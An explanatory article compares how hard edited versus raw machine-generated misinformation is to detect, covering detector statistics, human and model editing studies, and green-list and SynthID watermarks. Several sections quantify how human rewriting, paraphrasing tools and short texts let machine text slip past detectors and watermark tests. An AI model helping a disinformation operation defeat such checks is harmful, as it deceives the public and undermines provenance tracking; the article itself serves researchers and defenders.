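# Edited machine-generated misinformation and unedited generated spam: which is harder to detect

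## What counts as editing, and what counts as detection

Machine-generated misinformation is false or misleading text that a language model produced. It becomes disinformation when someone spreads it to deceive. A publisher can post such text unchanged, often in very large quantities, or can first pick the best of several outputs, correct one, or have it reworded. Whether these steps make a falsehood harder to detect depends on how researchers define "editing" and "detection", and their definitions differ.

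A language model is a program that calculates how probable each possible next word in a text is. Software picks one of the probable words, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the text ends. GPT-2, the OpenAI model that set off the public argument about machine-written disinformation, learned to do this from 8 million web pages, according to the company's announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019). Because each pick is partly random, the same request produces a different text every time, and quality varies. OpenAI reported that it took a few tries to get a good sample, and that about half the samples on familiar topics such as Brexit were reasonable. Newer models are far more fluent but use the same process. The process itself doesn't check whether a sentence is true, so it produces true and false sentences in the same way.

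### Where the concern came from

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but withheld the full version, citing possible uses such as misleading news articles, impersonation and faked social-media posts. The decision drew immediate objections. The Gradient published *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, and the digital-rights group EFF criticised the company for hinting at dangers without backing them up. OpenAI then released larger versions in stages over nine months. At the end of that period, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reported minimal evidence of misuse and observed that it was still difficult to get convincing messages from the model consistently without much human oversight.

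Researchers considered the role of human help from the start. One early worry was quantity. In Brookings' *Taking GPT-2 head-to-head with the New York Times* (2019), Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain warned that such models could add to media noise until citizens stopped listening. Their credibility experiments with GPT-2 covered both hand-picked and fully automated output. By 2021 the emphasis had moved to skilled operators. That year CSET, a research centre on security and technology at Georgetown University, published *Truth, Lies, and Automation*, which tested GPT-2's successor, GPT-3, on six disinformation tasks. GPT-3 needed little human involvement to produce many short variations on a theme such as climate change denial. For messages aimed at particular groups, or meant to change people's views, the researchers used a "human-machine team", in which people wrote the prompts and selected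 from the results. Axios' *The disinformation threat from text-generating AI* (2021) quoted the report's description of a future campaign, in which managers "review the system's outputs and select the most promising results".

### From model output to published text

*Raw output* is text published exactly as the model produced it. *Bulk machine text* is raw output in large quantities, usually published for advertising income or search traffic, or to flood a topic. *Curation*, the work of CSET's imagined managers, means choosing which of several outputs to publish without changing the words. The person contributes only by discarding the other drafts, which nobody outside the operation sees. *Light editing* corrects, cuts or replaces phrases but leaves most words in place, while *rewriting* changes most of the wording and keeps the claims. A person or a second model can do either, and researchers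 often call a model's edits polishing.

Light editing easily turns into rewriting, so an instruction to edit lightly is poor evidence that the changes were light. In *Beemo* (Artemova, Lucas and colleagues, 2024), 25 annotators with experience of refining model output corrected responses from ten models. They fixed factual errors, removed invented details and improved the style. The guidelines recommended changing 20–40% of each response, but the average change was 70%. Several annotators found it more effective to rewrite whole sections than to fix parts of them, although the core content remained even after heavy changes. When two models edited the same responses, GPT-4o changed about 60% of the text and Llama 3.1 about 80%, even though two of the three prompts asked for 20–40%.

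### Who created the text and who edited it

*Beyond the Final Actor* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the creator of a text, who supplies the content and the order of the argument, from the editor, who decides the wording. A human or a machine can fill each role, which gives four cases.

| | Edited by a person | Edited by a machine |
|---|---|---|
| **Created by a person** | Ordinary human writing | Human draft that a model polishes |
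| **Created by a machine** | Model output that a person corrects or rewrites | Raw output, or output that a model polishes |

Raw output has no editor in the ordinary sense. It sits in the bottom right-hand cell because a machine supplied both content and wording.

Edited text seems to keep some of its creator's traits. Li and colleagues counted how often texts used rhetorical relations, such as elaborating on a point or attributing it to someone, and compared the proportions on a scale where 1 means identical. "Humanized" machine text, meaning model output edited to hide its traits, averaged 0.95 when compared with the machine version and 0.86 when compared with the human one. The gap is small relative to the variation between individual texts, so it shows a tendency but is weak evidence of any one text's origin. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) describes a similar result from an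 experiment by Baumler and colleagues with 81 participants, in which editing moved the text towards the participant's own style but left it closer to the model's writing than to what the same person wrote unaided.

Many studies of "AI editing" are about the top right-hand cell, where a model edits human text. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (Shan, Lee and Hao, 2026) analysed 273,420 machine-edited texts, all of which began as human documents, and explicitly excludes edits of machine text in a footnote. The "AI-polished" class in *SnapJudge* (2026), a detector for scientific papers, also contains human passages that a model reworded. This emphasis makes sense because people often use models to edit existing text. In an OpenAI study of more than a million ChatGPT conversations, cited in *EditLens* (Thai, Emi and colleagues, 2025), about two-thirds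 of writing requests were to change text the user had supplied.

Edited machine-generated misinformation belongs in the bottom row. Data on human edits of machine text are much scarcer. Artemova and colleagues compared fifteen datasets and found human-edited machine text in three, including their own. Theirs was the largest, with 2,187 expert-edited texts.

The difference matters because the two kinds of edit move a detector's score in opposite directions. Thai and colleagues built a detector whose score rises with the amount of machine involvement. One pass of model editing raised the score of human texts by 0.38 on average, while the experts' edits in *Beemo* lowered the score of machine texts by 0.33. We therefore can't assume that a finding about student essays polished by a model also applies to a machine-written propaganda article that somebody has corrected by hand.

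### Measuring the size of an edit

The *edit ratio* puts a number on how much changed between two versions of a text. Shan and colleagues define it as

edit ratio = word-level Levenshtein distance ÷ number of words in the longer version

The Levenshtein distance is the smallest number of single-word insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one version into the other. A ratio of 0 means the versions are identical, and a ratio of 1 means no word stays in place.

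For example, suppose an editor changes the invented false claim "Bay leaf tea cures measles in two days" to "Drinking bay leaf tea cures measles within two days." The editor has inserted one word and replaced another, so the distance is 2, ignoring capitalization. Dividing by the nine words in the longer version gives a ratio of 2/9, or about 0.22.

The ratio does not measure how much an edit changes the meaning. Inserting "never" before "cures" in the original gives a ratio of only 1/9, about 0.11, but turns the falsehood into a true statement. The twelve-word version "Measles clears within 48 hours if you drink an infusion of bay" makes the same false claim as the original, but its ratio is 12/12, or 1. "Measles" and "bay" appear in both versions, but in reverse order and so far apart that replacing everything takes fewer steps than keeping either word. Curation always has a ratio of 0.

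Figures from different studies are not directly comparable either, since each measures change in its own way. The percentages in *Beemo* come from a different text-matching routine. Thai and colleagues compare numerical representations of the two texts' meaning, so a synonym counts for less than a new idea. *MixDetect* (Bao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) multiplies scope *Q*, the share of words affected, by intensity *M*, the average size of the change among those words, to get an overall magnitude, *S* = *QM*. A text with 80% of its words changed at an intensity of 0.25 and a text with 25% changed at 0.8 both score 0.2, though the first was lightly edited throughout and the second had a few sentences rewritten.

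### Origin, truth and coordination

Suppose a campaign organiser uses a model to expand the bay-leaf claim into a 300-word post, and 400 accounts publish variants of it within an hour. Detection software estimates from the wording whether a machine wrote the posts (*origin detection*). A fact-checker compares the claim with medical evidence and rates it false, whoever wrote it (*fact-checking*). The platform's abuse team looks at the accounts (*coordination detection*). Solaiman and colleagues list the kind of evidence such a team can use: how long a text took to write, how many accounts share an internet address, and who is connected to whom. The team could remove the accounts on that evidence even if every post were accurate and typed by hand.

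If the organiser then pays someone to reword all 400 posts, the detector's result may well change, but the claim will still be false and the accounts will still be linked.

The answer to one question does not settle the others. If a worried grandmother types the bay-leaf sentence herself, the text is human-written and false, and there is no network to find. A hospital's measles leaflet may be accurate and machine-written. Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News*, tested how well style alone can separate truth from falsehood when a machine writes both. They had a model add sentences to CNN articles and simulated a responsible user, who accepted only correct sentences, and a malicious one, who accepted only false ones. A classifier could spot a single machine-written sentence within a human article with high accuracy,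 but it told the false sentences from the true ones only 71% of the time. In a second test, the researchers inserted and deleted words such as "not" in *New York Times* articles. The classifier was right 53% of the time with two such changes per article and 65% of the time with ten. The models and the classifier are old, but the explanation does not depend on their age. People's style tends to change when they lie, but a model's style need not change when it writes something false.

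Studies of readers now often score judgments of origin and truth separately. *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) asked 1,054 participants whether a person or a machine had written a news text and whether the text was legitimate or fake. A reader can get one answer right and the other wrong for the same text. In *Interrupting the Chain* (2026), participants correctly identified the origin of true machine-written items 44.6% of the time, worse than guessing, but correctly judged their truth 65.8% of the time.

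Because GPT-3's writing blended in so well with human writing, CSET advised defenders to go after fake accounts and other infrastructure rather than try to work out who or what wrote the text.

### Reading a detector's results

Most detectors give each text a score, and someone then chooses a threshold above which a text counts as machine-written. Suppose a detector tested on 1,000 human texts and 1,000 machine texts flags 10 of the human texts and 700 of the machine texts. Its *false-positive rate* is 1%, and its *detection rate* is 70%. A lower threshold would flag more texts of both kinds, so a detection rate means little without the false-positive rate. Geng and Poibeau (2025) point out in *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text* that a single accuracy figure is worse, because 85% accuracy means 15% errors but doesn't show how many are false positives and how many are missed machine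 texts.

*AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarises a detector's performance across all thresholds. It is the probability that a randomly chosen machine text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen human text. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A detector with a high AUROC can still perform poorly at the strict thresholds needed when a false accusation would do serious harm. Li and colleagues had detectors sort texts into four classes like those in the table above. One detector with an average AUROC of 0.96 identified only 49% of the purely machine-generated texts at a threshold that wrongly placed 1% of the other texts in that class.

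The prevalence of machine text also matters. If 2,000 of 100,000 posts on a platform are machine-written, the imaginary detector above flags 1,400 of them, along with 980 of the 98,000 human posts. About 41% of the posts it flags are therefore human-written, even though its false-positive rate is only 1%.

All these figures rely on an agreed definition of machine-written text, but Geng and Poibeau found no consistent one. One definition they quote includes any text a machine has "produced, modified, or extended". By that definition, a detector is right to flag a human essay whose grammar a machine corrected, though the same flag would be a false positive under a narrower definition.

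An investigator who suspects a whole network can use a much less sensitive detector than a teacher checking one essay. Solaiman and colleagues report a test by the Middlebury Institute of International Studies in which a detector missed most of the text from specially trained versions of GPT-2 but almost never flagged human writing. With so few false alarms, flags on even one or two percent of a network's posts are reason to suspect that a language model wrote some of them.

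## How detection software works, and what editing does to it

Detection software estimates a text's origin from the finished words alone. It doesn't need the prompt, earlier drafts or help from the company behind the model. Watermarking, by contrast, requires the model's own software to mark the text during generation. Most detectors either measure how predictable the words are to a language model or learn the difference between human and machine writing from labelled examples. Editing changes the words that both kinds of detector rely on, and its effect depends a good deal on whether a person or another model does the editing.

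### Likelihood methods

A language model calculates a probability for every possible next word, so software can also use it to score a text that somebody else wrote. The usual summary of these probabilities is *perplexity*:

perplexity = exp( −(1/*n*) × Σ log *p*(*wᵢ* | earlier words) )

Here *n* is the number of words, *wᵢ* is the word in position *i*, and *p* is the probability that the model assigns to that word, given the words before it. Suppose a four-word phrase has the probabilities 0.5, 0.4, 0.25 and 0.2. Their product is 0.01, and the perplexity is 0.01 to the power of −1/4, or about 3.2. On average, each word was about as hard to predict as a choice among three equally likely words. If an editor replaces the last word with one whose probability is 0.002, the perplexity rises to 10. Machine text tends to have low perplexity because the generating software picks probable words, so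 the replacement makes the phrase look more human. In a 400-word article, a single such replacement would raise perplexity by only about 1%.

Perplexity on its own is a poor test, because plenty of human writing is predictable. Recipes, legal notices and well-known quotations all score low. DetectGPT, which Eric Mitchell and colleagues introduced in 2023, therefore compares each text *x* with slightly reworded copies of itself, *x̃*:

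score = ( log *p*(*x*) − mean of log *p*(*x̃*) ) ÷ standard deviation of log *p*(*x̃*)

A second model makes reworded copies of the text by replacing some of the phrases. Machine text tends to sit near a local peak of probability, where almost any rewording makes it less probable. Human text usually isn't near such a peak, so rewording may raise or lower its probability. If a machine text has a log-probability of −100 and its copies average −112 with a standard deviation of 4, its score is the difference divided by the standard deviation, 12/4 = 3. A human text at −140 whose copies average −141, with the same standard deviation, scores 0.25. Researchers call this score *curvature* because it reflects how sharply probability falls around the text. A later method, Fast-DetectGPT, saves time by comparing each word with alternatives the model could have picked in the same place, instead of using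 reworded copies.

Binoculars, which Abhimanyu Hans and colleagues presented in 2024, deals with another weakness of perplexity. If someone requests an article on an odd subject, the output will contain odd words and score high even though no person wrote any of it. Binoculars corrects for this with two similar models:

*B* = log-perplexity of the text under model 1 ÷ cross-perplexity of models 1 and 2

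cross-perplexity = −(1/*n*) × Σᵢ Σ*ᵥ* *p₁*(*v*) log *p₂*(*v*)

The inner sum covers every word *v* that could come next, so cross-perplexity measures how unlikely model 1's predictions are, on average, under model 2. An unusual topic raises both the numerator and the denominator, but the ratio stays low for machine text because both rise together. People tend to choose words that a model rates as less likely than another model's predictions, so human text gets a higher ratio.

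These formulas suggest why editing by hand affects detection scores. When a person replaces a word, the new word's low probability raises the numerator of the Binoculars ratio. The denominator does not change at that position because it depends only on the preceding words there. DetectGPT's score should drop too, because the edit moves the text away from a peak in probability. If another model replaces the word, it will usually choose a probable one, so both scores should move less. Curation, or picking outputs by hand, does not change their words, so their scores stay the same.

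### Trained classifiers

Developers train a classifier to recognise machine writing from examples, and the result depends heavily on which examples they use. They typically start with a language model that already turns text into numbers, show it many texts labelled "human" or "machine", and adjust it until its output is close to 1 for machine texts and close to 0 for human ones.

*LLMTrace* (Tolstykh, Tsybina and colleagues, 2025) is one of the broadest collections of such examples, with English and Russian texts from 38 models in nine genres. Its best classifier caught 98% of machine texts at a false-positive rate of about 1%. For machine text, *F1* is a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of flagged texts that are machine-written with the share of machine-written texts that are flagged. The classifier's F1 was 0.99, against 0.69 for Fast-DetectGPT, the best of the likelihood methods.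 DetectGPT was barely better than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.58, and Binoculars scored 0.02 on Russian text.

The comparison favours the classifier because it had trained on texts from the same collection. However, when the researchers removed a whole family of models from the training data and tested the classifier on one of its members, the F1 score fell by about 0.01 at most across the three families they tried.

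Some unedited output is also hard to detect. *TSM-Bench* (2026) found that a range of detectors performed poorly on text that models wrote for specific Wikipedia tasks, such as summarising. The task and the source material constrain what the model can write, so the result resembles human text more closely than an article written from an open request. A propagandist who has a model summarise a real news story with a false detail added may, without meaning to, also get text that is harder to detect, though the benchmark did not cover that case.

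### The style of generated text, and of machine-edited human text

Researchers can rarely tell which traits a large classifier responds to. Shan and colleagues used a classifier simple enough to inspect. For each text, it calculates 14 features, such as average sentence length and the share of punctuation, multiplies each by a weight and converts the total into a probability. The researchers ran it on about 45,000 human and generated texts, covering eight models and five kinds of writing: Wikipedia articles, how-to guides, scientific abstracts, Reddit answers and Reddit stories.

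Accuracy was above 90% in 13 of 14 conditions and 79% in the other, which used text from GPT-OSS 120B, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights. Two features were consistently useful. *Lexical diversity*, the variety of words in a text, was on average two standard deviations higher in generated text than in human text. *Entropy*, which is high when a text uses its vocabulary evenly and low when it repeats a few words often, was one standard deviation higher in generated text.

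The same features look different when a model edits human writing. In the 273,420 machine-edited versions of human documents, lexical diversity was only slightly higher than in the originals, and entropy was lower. Lexical density changed the most. This is the share of words that carry content, such as nouns and verbs, rather than words like "of" and "the". It fell, on average, by 3.1 times the standard deviation of the changes, although it had hardly helped to identify generated text.

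A detector trained on the style of raw output therefore can't rely on finding a weaker form of that style in human text that a machine has polished. The 14-feature classifier separated machine-edited from fully generated text almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.98, but scored 0.80 when separating machine-edited from untouched human text. A version of EditLens, the detector that Thai and colleagues built to measure machine editing, scored 0.85 on the first comparison and 0.97 on the second.

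Shan and colleagues left out edited machine text, so their study doesn't show whether correcting a generated article also removes its high entropy and varied vocabulary.

### When a person edits machine text

*Beemo*, the collection of machine responses that 25 experienced annotators corrected, provides the most direct evidence. Artemova and colleagues ran 33 detector configurations on it and concluded that expert editing evades detection, while text edited by another model was unlikely to pass as human. The annotators' job was to improve the responses, and evading detection was a by-product. In a survey, they said they looked for convoluted passives, repetition and odd openings, and some read the result aloud as a final check. They also shortened the texts from an average of 216 tokens (words or parts of words) to 184.

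It is less clear how little editing is enough to fool detectors. *Meet Beemo*, a summary by Toloka, which co-created the dataset, claims in its headline that tweaking 20% of a text fools 80% of detectors. The headline gives no false-positive rate, and the average expert edit was far larger, at 70%.

Later detectors also give lower scores after human edits. EditLens scores text from 0 for human to 1 for fully generated, and Thai and colleagues found that human editing lowered the score in 88.9% of *Beemo* pairs. The average drop was 0.33, with a standard deviation of 0.30, so some edits changed the score a lot and others barely at all.

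Tolstykh and colleagues studied a different task, in which the detector must mark the exact passages that a machine wrote. A marked passage counts as correct if its overlap with the true passage is at least half of the total text the two cover. They made mixed texts in three ways and tested two detectors on each. The figures below are mean average precision, which measures how well a detector finds the right passages without marking wrong ones, on a scale from 0 to 1.

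| How the mixed text came about | Smaller detector | Larger detector |
|---|---|---|
| A model filled gaps in a human text | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| A model continued a human text | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| A person edited a machine text | 0.66 | 0.73 |

Manual editing was the hardest case for both detectors. The researchers attribute this to human changes interrupting the regular statistical pattern that the detector follows. Longer texts were also harder across the dataset. The larger detector found 84% of the machine passages in texts of up to 200 words, but 15% in texts of 2,000 words or more. Nearly all the passages it marked were correct, so its typical mistake in long articles was to miss machine text without any sign that something was wrong. However, the test measured how well detectors locate passages, and a detector that draws the boundaries badly may still detect that a machine helped write the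 text.

### MixDetect and the direction of an edit

Bao and colleagues designed MixDetect to estimate machine editing word by word. For training, they matched each machine-edited text with its human original. A word that survived from the original counted as unedited. A replacement got an intensity between 0 and 1, depending on how far its meaning in context was from the word it replaced, and an inserted word got the maximum of 1. Once trained, the detector needs only the finished text. For each word, it predicts the probability of an edit, *q*, and the intensity of that edit, *μ*, and averages their product over all *n* words:

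*S* = (1/*n*) × Σ *qᵢ* *μᵢ* = *Q* × *M*

*Q* is the scope of the editing and *M* its intensity, as in the earlier definition of editing magnitude. Despite its name, *S* measures only machine editing. In 86 sets of argumentative essays, *S* averaged 0.0109 for both first drafts and human revisions, but 0.594 for model revisions. The detector was therefore responding to something specific to machine wording, not just to signs of revision.

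Bao and colleagues then tested two versions of MixDetect on machine-written text that people had edited. The texts came from *Beemo* and from LAMP, a set of about 1,000 machine-written passages of fiction and non-fiction that professional writers had improved. The "Edit-Only" version was trained only on human and machine-edited texts, while the "Full" version was also trained on fully generated texts.

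| Human edits of machine text | Pairs in which *S* fell | Average change in *S* |
|---|---|---|
| *Beemo*, Edit-Only | 66.5% | −0.070 |
| *Beemo*, Full | 70.4% | −0.168 |
| LAMP, Edit-Only | 96.8% | −0.192 |
| LAMP, Full | 78.0% | −0.116 |

On LAMP, larger edits went with larger drops in *S* (a correlation of −0.75 in the Edit-Only version). The dataset marks where the writers made changes, and *S* fell by 0.309 in those places. It also fell by 0.106 in passages the writers left alone, probably because the detector reads each word in context, so a new phrase affects the scores of the words around it.

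The professionals in LAMP lowered scores more consistently than the annotators in *Beemo*, where about three in ten edits failed to lower the score. Part of the difference lies in the detector, since EditLens reacted to the *Beemo* edits much more often than MixDetect did. These paired comparisons support the claim that human editing usually makes machine text look more human. But a corrected article escapes a detector only if its score falls below the threshold for a flag, and the comparisons don't show how often that would happen in use.

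Editing by another model had the opposite effect in MixDetect. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 each edited the *Beemo* responses under three different prompts, and the average *S* rose in every setting, by 0.030 to 0.158. When Thai and colleagues had models edit 412 fully generated documents, the EditLens score fell by only 0.05 on average.

A likely reason for the disagreement is that EditLens already scores raw output close to the maximum, which leaves little room for a rise. Scores from the Full version of MixDetect, which had learned to give generated text the maximum score, also rose less than those from the Edit-Only version under all six combinations of editor and prompt. Neither study tests this explanation. Both studies find that ordinary machine polishing does little to make machine text look human, and that human edits do more. Polishing articles with a second model may therefore improve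 an operation's prose without helping it evade these detectors.

In a 2023 study, Kalpesh Krishna and colleagues reported that software built specifically to paraphrase cut DetectGPT's detection rate from 70.3% to 4.6% at a false-positive rate of 1%.

### Sorting texts into three or four classes

A corrected machine article and a polished human one can both get middling scores, so newer detectors try to sort texts into more than two classes. This is useful in practice because, as Wang, Zhang and colleagues point out in *Real, Fake, or Manipulated*, a document written entirely by a model is more likely to spread misinformation than one a model only translated or checked for grammar.

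Thai et al. and Bao et al. both used the test set made for EditLens to measure how well detectors distinguish human, fully generated and machine-edited text. The table gives macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three classes.

| Detector | Type | Result in Thai and colleagues | Result in Bao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | Likelihood method | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | Likelihood method | 0.57 | 0.41 |
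| Pangram | Commercial classifier | 0.70 | not tested |
| GPTZero | Commercial classifier | 0.73 | not tested |
| EditLens | Trained to measure editing | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| MixDetect (Full) | Trained to measure editing | not tested | 0.92 |

The two detectors trained to measure editing, MixDetect and EditLens, score well above the rest and close to each other. Bao and colleagues compared MixDetect with a small version of EditLens, while EditLens's 0.90 comes from a version with 24 billion parameters. MixDetect's lead over the small version was much clearer on emails, which neither had trained on, at 0.87 to 0.67.

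Both detectors also had an advantage because they had learned from the training half of the same dataset. Three of the four EditLens researchers work at Pangram Labs, which makes Pangram, though they report that Pangram trailed GPTZero.

In this table, "machine-edited" means human text that a model edited, and a false article that a model wrote and a person corrected has no class of its own. Li and colleagues' four-class test includes a related category, "humanized" machine text. Their detector, RACE, divides a text into clauses and links them in a tree by how they relate, such as when one clause elaborates on another or contrasts with it. It uses the wording of the clauses as evidence of who edited the text and the shape of the tree as evidence of who created it.

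At a false-positive rate of 1% for each class, RACE correctly identified 99% of human texts, 84% of polished human texts, 74% of raw machine texts and 75% of humanized machine texts. By this measure, Li and colleagues found raw machine text no easier to identify than humanized text. CoCo, the strongest competing detector on average, identified 79% of humanized texts but only 64% of raw ones.

This seems to contradict the *Beemo* results, but here the detector has a different task, which is to identify the exact class. Raw output and polished human text both contain machine wording, so a detector can easily confuse the two. If it labels a raw machine article "polished", that counts as an error, even though it has detected the machine's involvement.

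Likelihood methods did very badly at sorting texts into four classes. Fast-DetectGPT identified 26% of raw machine texts and 0.1% of humanized ones. It gives each text a single score, which can't separate two mixed classes that both fall in the middle of the scale. The researchers added a small classifier to these methods, but this raised Fast-DetectGPT's figure for humanized text to only 4%.

RACE performed much worse on unfamiliar material. When the researchers trained it on essays, abstracts and creative writing and then tested it on news, its average detection rate across the four classes fell from 83% to 44%. This matters because false articles often imitate news, and an investigator can seldom count on having labelled examples from the same source. Li and colleagues advise against acting on RACE's predictions without a manual check. They did not test texts after several rounds of editing.

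### Newer models and commercial products

Models have improved faster than the datasets that researchers use to test detectors. The machine texts in *Beemo* came from open models released in 2023 and early 2024, with 2 billion to 70 billion parameters, so it can't show how a careful editor would change the output of a current system.

Shan and colleagues tested unedited text from two more recent models. Their 14-feature classifier was right 82.1% of the time for Gemini-3-Flash and 78.6% for GPT-5.4-mini, compared with 92% for the main collection. Newer models may write in a more human style, but the lower figures could also come partly from the set-up of these smaller tests. When the researchers generated 1,000 new texts with Llama 8B, an older and much smaller model, accuracy was 80 to 82%, compared with 98% for the same model in the main experiment.

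In *LLMTrace*, text from newer models was easier to detect. The detector located passages from leading commercial models well, with F1 scores of 0.83 to 0.90, and did worst on small open models, with scores of 0.29 to 0.50. Tolstykh and colleagues attribute the low scores to the small number of training examples from those models. An obscure model might therefore protect a disinformation campaign better than an advanced one, at least until detectors are trained on its output.

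The commercial products look strong on raw output. In the test by Thai and colleagues, Pangram had an F1 score of 0.89 on fully generated text and GPTZero had 0.90. On machine-edited human text, their scores dropped to 0.43 and 0.51. Pangram almost always gives a score close to 0 or 1, which leaves little room for intermediate cases. GPTZero has since added a class for text "lightly edited by AI" and, by the company's own figures, correctly labels 65% of polished documents. The results for edited text all concern human drafts, so they don't measure how many hand-corrected machine articles the products would miss.

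### Polished human writing and false accusations

If a detector's operator lowers the threshold to catch corrected machine text, the detector will also wrongly flag more human writing. People who use a model to tidy their own prose are especially likely to be flagged. In *Almost AI, Almost Human*, Saha and Feizi (2025) had five models polish 300 human texts from before the spread of language models, with changes ranging from "extremely minor" to major. They discarded results that had strayed too far from the original meaning, then ran twelve detectors on about 15,000 texts.

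Detectors flagged many human texts after even the smallest AI edits. GLTR, an early likelihood-based tool, flagged 7% of the untouched human texts but 41% of those with extremely minor changes by GPT-4o. In one sample text, such changes affected only some commas, capital letters and italics. When Llama-2-7B polished the texts, ZeroGPT flagged 32% of them, Pangram 43% and GPTZero 65%.

The Llama-2 figures probably overstate the problem for people who use current tools. The model often went beyond the prompt, and the researchers discarded 456 of its 1,200 texts in this part of the study, compared with 48 for GPT-4o. On average, the detectors flagged 46% of the texts polished by Llama-2 and 23% of those polished by DeepSeek-V3, the newest of the five models. A writer's chance of being accused would then depend on which assistant they used.

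Several detectors also responded very little to the amount of polishing. Fast-DetectGPT flagged 10.1% of texts when the model was told to change 1% of the words, and 9.6% when it was told to change 75%. Subject matter had a larger effect, with speeches flagged most often and scientific abstracts least often.

If text counts as machine-written only when a machine invented the content, these flags are false accusations. Saha and Feizi recommend that detectors report the degree of machine involvement instead of a yes or no. The writer's background may also matter. In *Who Writes What*, Li and Wan (2025) examined how authors' characteristics affect detectors and called for work to reduce the resulting bias. Bao and colleagues warn against relying on MixDetect alone to decide questions of authorship or misconduct.

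### One million articles

To see how these errors add up, suppose a detector screens one million online articles, of which 100,000 are machine-written. That share is realistic. The Pew Research Center ran a detector on almost half a million English-language pages from July 2026 and found traces of machine writing or editing in roughly one in ten, according to Relevant Audience, a marketing site. Suppose also that the detector has a false-positive rate of 1% and catches 90% of unedited machine-written articles, but only 50% of edited ones. The 50% is an assumption, since none of the studies above measures the drop for corrected news articles.

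| | Raw output | After editing |
|---|---|---|
| Machine articles flagged | 90,000 | 50,000 |
| Human articles flagged | 9,000 | 9,000 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 91% | 85% |
| Machine articles missed | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| Machine share of unflagged articles | 1.1% | 5.3% |

Someone who looked only at the flagged articles might hardly notice the difference, because most flags would still be correct. But the number of machine-generated articles among the unflagged ones, which nobody checks, has grown fivefold.

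The operator could lower the threshold to catch 90% again. If that raised the false-positive rate to 5%, the detector would flag 45,000 human articles along with 90,000 machine ones, and a third of all flags would be wrong.

Light polishing of honest articles could do similar harm even if the threshold stayed the same. If 45,000 of the 900,000 human authors had a model correct their grammar, and the detector flagged 40% of their articles, close to the rate that Saha and Feizi measured for Pangram with Llama-2, it would flag 18,000 polished articles on top of 8,550 other human articles. With 50,000 edited machine articles also flagged, only 65% of the flags would be on machine-written articles.

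## Watermarks and disclosure labels after editing

A watermark is a statistical pattern that a model's software leaves in the words of a text. Someone with the right key can test for the pattern, which is evidence of the text's origin however human the text looks. Editing weakens the pattern because an editor's words don't follow it, but the loss is gradual and fairly easy to calculate.

### The green-list watermark

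John Kirchenbauer and colleagues introduced a widely studied design in 2023. Before the model picks each word, the software uses a secret key and the preceding words to divide the vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list. It then raises the score of every green word by a fixed amount, δ. Xie, Siddeek and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Post-generation Edits to Watermarked LLM Outputs via Combinatorial Watermarking*, write the new probability of a word *u* as

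*p*(*u*) = exp( *l*(*u*) + δ × green(*u*) ) ÷ Σ*ᵥ* exp( *l*(*v*) + δ × green(*v*) )

Here *l* is the model's original score for a word, green is 1 for words on the green list and 0 for the rest, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary.

Setting δ to 2 multiplies the weight of each green word by about 7.4. If "overcast" and "grey" are equally likely and only "overcast" is green, its probability rises from 50% to 88%. If a red word starts at 99.9%, its probability only drops to about 99.3%. The watermark therefore builds up where several words are likely, and a text full of names, dates and fixed phrases carries less of it. A higher δ strengthens the watermark but makes the writing worse.

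To test a text, someone with the key rebuilds the lists and counts the green words:

*z* = (*G* − *gT*) ÷ √( *g*(1 − *g*)*T* )

*G* is the number of green words among *T* words, and *g* is the share expected by chance. In a 200-word text with 140 green words and *g* = 0.5, *z* is 40/√50, or about 5.7. The tester converts *z* into a p-value, the probability that unmarked text would score at least as high, and flags the text if the p-value is below the chosen false-positive rate, as *Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023) describes. A *z* of 5.7 gives a p-value of about one in 130 million.

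If an editor who doesn't know the lists replaces 60 of the 200 words, the 140 surviving words still include about 98 green ones, and about 30 of the new words are green by chance. With 128 green words in total, *z* drops to 28/√50, or about 4.0, and the p-value rises to roughly one in 27,000. This is a best case for detection, because each green list depends on the words before it, so a replacement can also disturb the test for the words that follow.

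The same calculation gives these scores for other lengths:

| Length of text | Unedited | 30% of words replaced | 70% of words replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 words | 2.8 | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| 200 words | 5.7 | 4.0 | 1.7 |
| 800 words | 11.3 | 7.9 | 3.4 |

The last column is close to the average expert edit in *Beemo*. About 32 in a million unmarked texts should score above 4. With that threshold, the tester would miss the 50-word text even without edits. The tester would also miss the 200-word text with 30% of its words replaced, which scores 3.96. A hand-picked but unedited output keeps its full score.

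False alarms are more common in practice than these p-values suggest, because the formula assumes that scores for unmarked text follow a normal distribution. *A Resilient and Accessible Distribution-Preserving Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) found that the test's actual false-positive rate was consistently higher than the theoretical rate. *Flip, Don't Shuffle* (2026) also found that scores for unmarked model output were not normally distributed. A tester should therefore set the threshold using real unmarked text.

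Bulk publishing gives investigators more words to test. A single 40-word post would score about 2.5, but 50 such posts from one suspected network would score about 18 if tested together. The posts would need to come from the same watermarked model, and the tester would have to discard repeated phrases because they add no new evidence.

### What companies use in 2026

The main watermarking system in use is SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2024. Google applies SynthID to most of the text its AI generates, according to Information Age. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has adopted a version of it.

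Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that a random number normally settles the choice between suitable words such as "overcast" and "grey". SynthID-Text instead derives the choice from a key and the few words before it. It doesn't favour a list of words, so neither word becomes more likely overall, but someone with the key can check whether the choices match it. When Google tried this on part of its Gemini traffic, users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings showed no statistically significant difference between watermarked and unwatermarked responses.

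The green-list formula doesn't apply directly to SynthID-Text, but length and editing matter in both because each free word choice adds a little evidence. Anthropic expects some of the watermark to survive light editing and none to survive a rewrite that replaces every word. It also acknowledges that factual passages carry less of the mark.

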